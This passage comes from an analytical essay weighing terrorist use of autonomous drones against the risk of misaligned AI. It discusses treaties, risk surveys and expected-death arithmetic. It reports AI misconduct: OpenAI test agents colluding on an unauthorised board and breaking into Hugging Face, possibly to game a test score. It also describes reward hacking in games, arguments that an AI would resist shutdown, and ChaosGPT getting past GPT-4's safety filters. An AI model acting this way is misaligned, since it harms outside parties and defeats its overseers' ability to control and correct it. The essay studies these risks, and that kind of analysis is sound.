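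The resolution covers drones only if they are designed specifically to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It does not cover drones that carry conventional explosives.

Resolution 1373, which the UN Security Council adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires states to stop the supply of weapons, including drones, to terrorists. But it does not require the detailed controls on materials that Resolution 1540 does. The Council could adopt a resolution like 1540 for autonomous weapons that target people, requiring states to guard stockpiles, control exports and report bulk purchases. Russia and the United States could each veto it, though they might find it easier to accept than a treaty because it would not limit their own arsenals.

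### Whether a treaty would affect terrorists

A treaty against making autonomous weapons could hinder terrorists even though they would ignore it, because they need a supplier unless they build everything themselves. Russell argues that stopping people from converting civilian drones would be pointless if they could get autonomous weapons from a manufacturer. Major powers therefore have a reason of their own to support a ban on making these weapons.

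Russell's example is weaker than his argument. He writes that STM's Kargu drones reached non-state actors in Libya despite an arms embargo, but the UN panel described their use by forces on the side of the UN-backed government. The case therefore shows that an embargo can fail to keep such weapons out of a war, but not that they reached terrorists. The armed drones that the Houthis sent to Somalia are a better example of weapons reaching terrorists, though there were only five and nothing suggests that they chose their own targets.

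A simple calculation shows what a treaty could achieve:

weapons that leak = weapons that states hold × share that leaks

If states held a million autonomous weapons and one in a thousand leaked, small groups would obtain 1,000. With the values from the earlier illustration, those would kill about 125 people if one group launched them all. If a treaty reduced the stock by 90 per cent, only 100 would leak, enough to kill about 12 people. But if the countries with 80 per cent of the weapons refused to join, 800 of their weapons would leak even if every other country complied fully.

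Counting leaked weapons also understates their danger, because an army has already tested them and fitted the explosive. But a state would probably notice the loss of 1,000 weapons from one depot, and one group would find it hard to collect weapons leaked from many places.

The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines reduced the supply from factories but did not stop armed groups with explosives and time from making their own. Most countries have joined the treaty, and the legal trade in these mines has almost disappeared. Yet in 2018, improvised mines caused more than half of all the casualties that Landmine Monitor recorded from mines and leftover explosives.

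Autonomous drones are harder to improvise than mines, so restricting factory production might do more to limit them. This difference will shrink if AI makes the software easy to develop and civilian drones keep improving. A treaty could still slow that change, because states that don't mass-produce such weapons won't train thousands of people to build them or create cheap, purpose-built parts. Russell also suggests designing piloted military drones so that their onboard computers cannot fire the weapon, which would prevent someone who stole one from making it autonomous with new software alone.

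## How this risk compares with AI systems pursuing their own objectives

The controls described so far, from account bans to arms treaties, target people who want to kill. Many AI researchers worry at least as much about misaligned AI, whose own objectives could lead it to do harm, perhaps against the wishes of everyone who built or uses it. In misuse, a person supplies the intent and AI supplies some of the ability, whereas a misaligned system supplies both.

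Unintended deaths can result from perception errors rather than misalignment. A drone may have exactly the objective its owner intended but kill a farmer because it misidentifies a rake as a rifle.

### Where the classifications put autonomous weapons

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the risks by cause. Malicious use is caused by people who intend harm, while the risk from "rogue AIs", the paper's name for systems that pursue goals against human interests, comes from the AI system itself. The other two categories are accidents in the organisations that develop AI and races between companies or countries.

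They discuss autonomous weapons in their chapter on races, because armies may feel forced to build whatever their rivals are building. They think these weapons need not be a catastrophe in themselves, but could be an "on-ramp" to other catastrophes, including malicious use and loss of control. They also mention terrorists with drone swarms there, but their chapter on malicious use begins with engineered pathogens.

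*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. It counts loss of control as a malfunction, alongside fabricated information and faulty code. Its sections on malicious use cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but the report has no separate section on autonomous weapons.

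The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) left out autonomous weapons on the grounds that they use narrow AI, which developers train for one specific task, and that other forums already deal with them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also leaves out military uses, though it calls them an important part of the subject.

Each omission is reasonable, but together they leave out small groups that use a general model to write software for a narrow weapon. Most surveys of AI risk don't cover such groups, and the diplomats in Geneva negotiate mainly about the weapons of states. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) is an exception, and warns that wider availability of autonomous drones may increase the risk of targeted mass killings by non-state actors.

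Misuse and misalignment are also hard to separate when someone deliberately releases a dangerous system. In 2023, an open-source project called ChaosGPT bypassed GPT-4's safety filters and instructed the model to destroy humanity. The system looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but achieved nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss such cases under malicious use, while Bengio and colleagues do so under loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also acknowledges that people could cause a loss of control on purpose.

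### How the two risks differ

| | Small groups with autonomous drones | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sources | Any group that can get software, parts and explosives | Few developers, but many copies of each model |
| Capability required | Fairly simple AI and thousands of physical weapons | AI that can evade oversight and act alone for long periods |
| Largest plausible harm | Thousands of deaths, perhaps tens of thousands | Disputed, up to human extinction |
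| Evidence so far | Use by armies, and small attacks with simpler drones | Laboratory experiments and a few real incidents |
| Main remedies | Model safeguards, controls on materials, counter-drone defences | Research on alignment, limited permissions, monitoring, ways to shut systems down |

Misuse has far more possible sources than AI systems pursuing their own objectives. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause a disaster. Only a few companies train frontier models. But each may run thousands of copies of the same model, and any fault left by training is present in all of them, whereas people who use the same chatbot do not share a motive in the same way.

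A group could use fairly simple software to run indiscriminate drones, because the harder part is making and hiding the weapons. To escape control, an AI system would have to deceive its overseers, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut it down. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that no current system could combine these abilities, though their evidence stopped before December 2025. They noted that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

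A misaligned system trying to use physical weapons would meet many of the same obstacles as a small group. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such a system could steal money and hire people to do physical work. But those people might talk to the police, as people in human conspiracies do. A system that attacked only through computer networks would avoid this problem.

The two risks differ greatly in the largest harm they could plausibly cause. With the illustrative values used earlier, 80,000 drones would kill about 10,000 people, and the attack would end when the drones ran out. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think a misaligned AI system could cause human extinction. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would reveal the danger in time.

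Some measures address only one of the two risks. Licensing explosives does nothing about a misaligned system that works through computers, and a sect could still misuse an AI model that is aligned well enough to follow its instructions. Other measures help with both. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, propose making developers legally liable for damage their models cause, whether through misuse or through failure to act as users intended.

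### How a system could come to have its own objectives

An AI system's objective can be wrong because the people who set it measured the wrong thing. In 2016, OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The developers wanted the system to race, but it found a place where it could score by hitting the same three targets over and over, and it never finished the race.

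A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct objective. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Neither failure is dangerous in a game. The argument for a larger danger is that almost any objective gives a capable system reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. Russell illustrated this with a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, the robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

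This shows why a planning system might resist shutdown, but not how often real systems will. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three co-authors separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered that property fully, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory.

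The evidence has been judged to make loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not an estimate of the probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but the models might have been imitating patterns in artificial test scenarios instead of deceiving anyone for a purpose. The two available studies of whether models can copy themselves without help had conflicting results.

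Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. Three of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which funded *Slaughterbots* and campaigns about extreme risks. Both facts make their cautious verdict more credible, because either could have biased them towards a more alarming one. However, the studies covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

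The review also seems to conflict with Bengio and colleagues, who report that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them. Uuk and colleagues rated this kind of ability, called situational awareness, "weakly implausible", because a model may answer questions about itself from memorised text. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since a model could recognise a typical test question while knowing little about itself. Even that ability would undermine safety testing, because a model might behave well only during tests.

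Better tests will not remove all the uncertainty. Uuk and colleagues note that researchers could not responsibly test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions. Researchers could not responsibly stage a realistic drone attack on a city either, but the war in Ukraine provides some real-world evidence about that risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

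METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

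The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so attacking computers was close to the work OpenAI had set them, but attacking another company was not. One interpretation is that they used forbidden means to pursue the goal their developers had given them, a high score. This would be reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly.

Another interpretation is that training had left the agents with a lasting objective of their own, such as getting high scores or finding out how scores are determined. Agents with such an objective might behave similarly in ordinary use, whereas agents only trying to pass the current test might stop once it is over. Researchers could investigate this by running the same agents with no score at stake, or by giving them the scoring program at the start. If the agents still attacked other companies, it would seem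 much less plausible that they had only been trying to pass the test.

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, examined the case. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives a failure of basic cybersecurity as the default explanation. The panel's more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory.

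Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Uuk and colleagues use the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and the break-in seems to meet that test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI asks whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, and the break-in does not meet that test because OpenAI contained the agents. One of Bengio's two groups said in February that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, while the other warned in September that its main ingredients had come together. Both can be right because the definitions differ.

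The break-in is strong evidence that large numbers of AI agents can harm outsiders in ways their developers did not intend, but weak evidence that the agents seek power or would resist being shut down. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

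About 700 agents joined the attack without anyone having to recruit them, which makes it more plausible that AI could take over some of the organising work that now exposes a small group's plot. The agents' messages still left a record for investigators.

### Many groups with a small chance each

Suppose that 1,000 groups each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack in a given year. If their chances are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

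P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Over ten years this rises to about 63 per cent. With only 100 such groups, the yearly chance would be about 1 per cent. Both inputs are invented, and the second is far too high if making thousands of weapons in secret is as hard as it seems.

A new tool that helped every group would make a cluster of attacks more likely, even if it left the average number of attacks unchanged. Suppose no group can succeed without such a tool, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it gives every group a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Each group's average chance is still 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one attack falls to 6.3 per cent, but the chance of two or more rises from about 0.5 per cent to 2.6 per cent.

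The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies become much better at preventing crime and cooperating globally. In one of his examples, anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials, and a few of the world's billions of people would want to destroy a city.

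Drones might one day give many people the means to kill on a large scale, which fits the first half of this argument. They fit the second half less well because Bostrom's threshold for devastation is very high. At least 15 per cent of the world's population would have to die, or world economic output would have to fall by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people, and killing that many would take almost 10 billion drones at eight weapons per death.

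A pathogen is much closer to Bostrom's example. Governments would also have time to respond after a first drone massacre, for instance by restricting sales, but they cannot recall a pathogen that is already spreading.

The remedies could do great harm themselves. Bostrom considers very intensive surveillance as a way to stop the few people who would use such a technology, and he recognises that it could help a tyrant. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments might respond to the danger from small groups by building a lasting totalitarian regime. Surveillance on that scale would be hard to justify to prevent attacks that kill thousands, since less intrusive measures, such as reporting bulk purchases, might stop most such attacks.

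### A bounded attack and an unlikely catastrophe

Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Together, the 1,000 groups would carry out an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year. If each attack killed 10,000 people, expected deaths would be 1,000 a year. The next table shows expected deaths from a misaligned system that might kill all 8 billion people on Earth.

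| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 8 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 |

On these invented values, misaligned AI is the greater risk if its yearly chance of killing everyone is above 1 in 8 million. No existing evidence could distinguish a chance of 1 in 1 million from 1 in 100 million. The toll from drone attacks is uncertain too. If each attack killed 100 people, the expected toll would be only 10 a year, and the threshold would fall to 1 in 800 million.

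Kempkey and colleagues use a similar formula for terrorism, multiplying the rate of attempts by the success rate and the severity. They chose not to use one for loss of control because they think the result would look more precise than it is.

A calculation like this also lets any imagined catastrophe outrank a real danger, as long as the catastrophe could kill everyone and nobody can prove its probability is zero. But those who worry most about misaligned AI don't usually rely on tiny probabilities. If the yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people were 1 per cent, the expected toll would be 80 million a year. They disagree with sceptics mainly about whether the probability is substantial or close to zero, which the calculation cannot settle.

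Even if it were clear which risk is larger, funders would still need to know how much a programme could reduce each one. Suppose one programme could halve the risk from drones, and another with the same cost could reduce the risk from misaligned AI by 1 per cent. If each catastrophe had a 1 in 1 million chance of happening in a given year, the first programme would save an expected 500 lives a year and the second 80, even though misaligned AI would be the larger risk.

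### Where one risk affects the other

Some ways of preventing misuse make an AI system harder to control. A model that does whatever its user asks is easy for anyone to control, including a small group that wants to build weapons. Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests, which often requires a model to judge what a user intends. Uuk and colleagues, drawing on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, write that the more freedom a system has to interpret its orders, the less reliably people can predict what it will do.

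This conflict is smaller if the model refuses only what its developer wants it to refuse. Such a model can refuse to help a terrorist and still accept correction from the company that trained it. A model that secretly sabotaged work it disapproved of would be much more worrying, even if the first thing it sabotaged was a weapon. But if developers choose what their models refuse, a few companies decide what everyone else may do with the technology.

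An AI system could also take over autonomous weapons that people built. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that cyberattacks could hijack such weapons, and that poorly controlled weapons would make any loss of control deadlier. If a misaligned system could launch all of a state's one million weapons near people, the values used earlier would imply about 125,000 deaths.

Taking over these weapons would be much harder than taking over a website. Weapons in storage may have no charge, no munition attached and nobody within range. A drone without a radio, like Russia's V2U, is also hard to hijack in flight, though someone could alter its software before launch. Russell suggests that a piloted drone's computer should be physically unable to fire the weapon, which would help against both a thief and a misaligned system.

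A misaligned system could conceivably help a small group as well. Nobody has reported such a case, but Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that gives allies advanced weapons technology in return for protection and resources. It would act rather like a state sponsor, except that it would have no territory to lose in retaliation.

War could make both risks worse. Besides spreading skills to armed groups, it may push armies to deploy AI systems before anyone has tested them properly. Weak governments may let AI do the work of missing officials, and failures would be harder to notice in the confusion. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their study, partly because it assumes that countries outside the great powers will obtain highly capable AI. They add that AI could help people monitor events in a war.

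Releasing a model's parameters weakens the safeguards against misuse, but its effect on the risk of misalignment is more mixed. Outside researchers can look inside an open-weight model for objectives its developers missed, but if they find one, nobody can recall all the copies of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to build a shared off-switch for dangerous AI systems, which would be much less useful against a model running on thousands of private computers.

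### Which risk to put first

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was more worried about powerful technologies spreading to people who would abuse them than about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The case for putting misuse first is that malicious people already exist, while a dangerously misaligned system may never exist. Measures against misuse can also build on existing laws and knowledge of past crimes.

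Uuk and colleagues give this position some support by advising regulators with limited resources not to neglect risks that have stronger evidence. But they warn against demanding the same evidence for every risk, because some are harder to study. This argument is also a better reason to work on familiar forms of misuse than on mass drone attacks, which have not happened either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rank misaligned AI as the greater risk in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot precisely choose a system's objectives, and that a superintelligent system with almost any unintended objective would wipe out humanity. People can learn from a terrorist attack and prevent the next one, but if this argument is right, nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

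Their conclusion depends on the disputed claims that developers will build superintelligence and that it will escape control on the first serious attempt. The break-in at Hugging Face makes it more plausible that AI systems will pursue unintended objectives. But it provides little evidence about superintelligence, and OpenAI has been able to study that failure and respond to it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the extinction doctrine. It contrasts this with a dominance doctrine, which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence could overpower all others, possibly with weapons that include huge drone swarms. People who hold the dominance doctrine see a powerful state, rather than a small group, as the main danger from autonomous weapons.

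In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, treats misaligned AI and misuse as separate, serious dangers. He does not think misalignment is inevitable, but considers it a real risk because training can go wrong in strange and unpredictable ways. Of the ways individuals might use AI for mass destruction, he worries most about biology. He discusses drone swarms mainly as a tool a government could use to seize or keep power.

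Amodei's essay therefore gives little direct support to the claim about small groups and drones. He also has a commercial interest in how governments respond to all these risks, since his company sells frontier models and would have to follow any rules. Warnings can help the company by advertising how powerful its products are, but they can also hurt it by inviting regulation.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that either risk calls for exceptional measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control with familiar tools such as audits and limits on access. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They prefer defences against misuse that lie outside the model, since developers often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Both also contributed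 to the report by Bengio and colleagues, so people can agree on the evidence and still disagree about the danger.

The findings on drones mostly fit their advice about misuse, because explosives controls and purchase reports work whichever AI model an attacker uses. The break-in fits their account less well. A basic security failure made it possible, as they might expect, but 700 agents joined an unauthorised attack, which is unlike most failures of ordinary software.

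Amadori and colleagues group similar views under a replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without producing decisive weapons or causing human extinction. This doctrine is compatible with some danger from small groups, because an attack that killed 1,000 people would neither decide a war nor threaten humanity's survival.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a strict ranking because the risks can cause one another. For example, a company racing its competitors might neglect security, and criminals could then steal its model. They also think that a society that tolerates smaller harms can drift towards larger ones. These connections are a good reason to favour measures that help with both risks, such as protecting models from theft and testing whether they can copy themselves or manipulate people.

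But when a measure reduces one risk and worsens the other, even regulators who refuse to rank the two must decide how much of an increase to accept. For example, releasing a model openly may help researchers find a hidden objective in it, but may also help a small group build a weapon.
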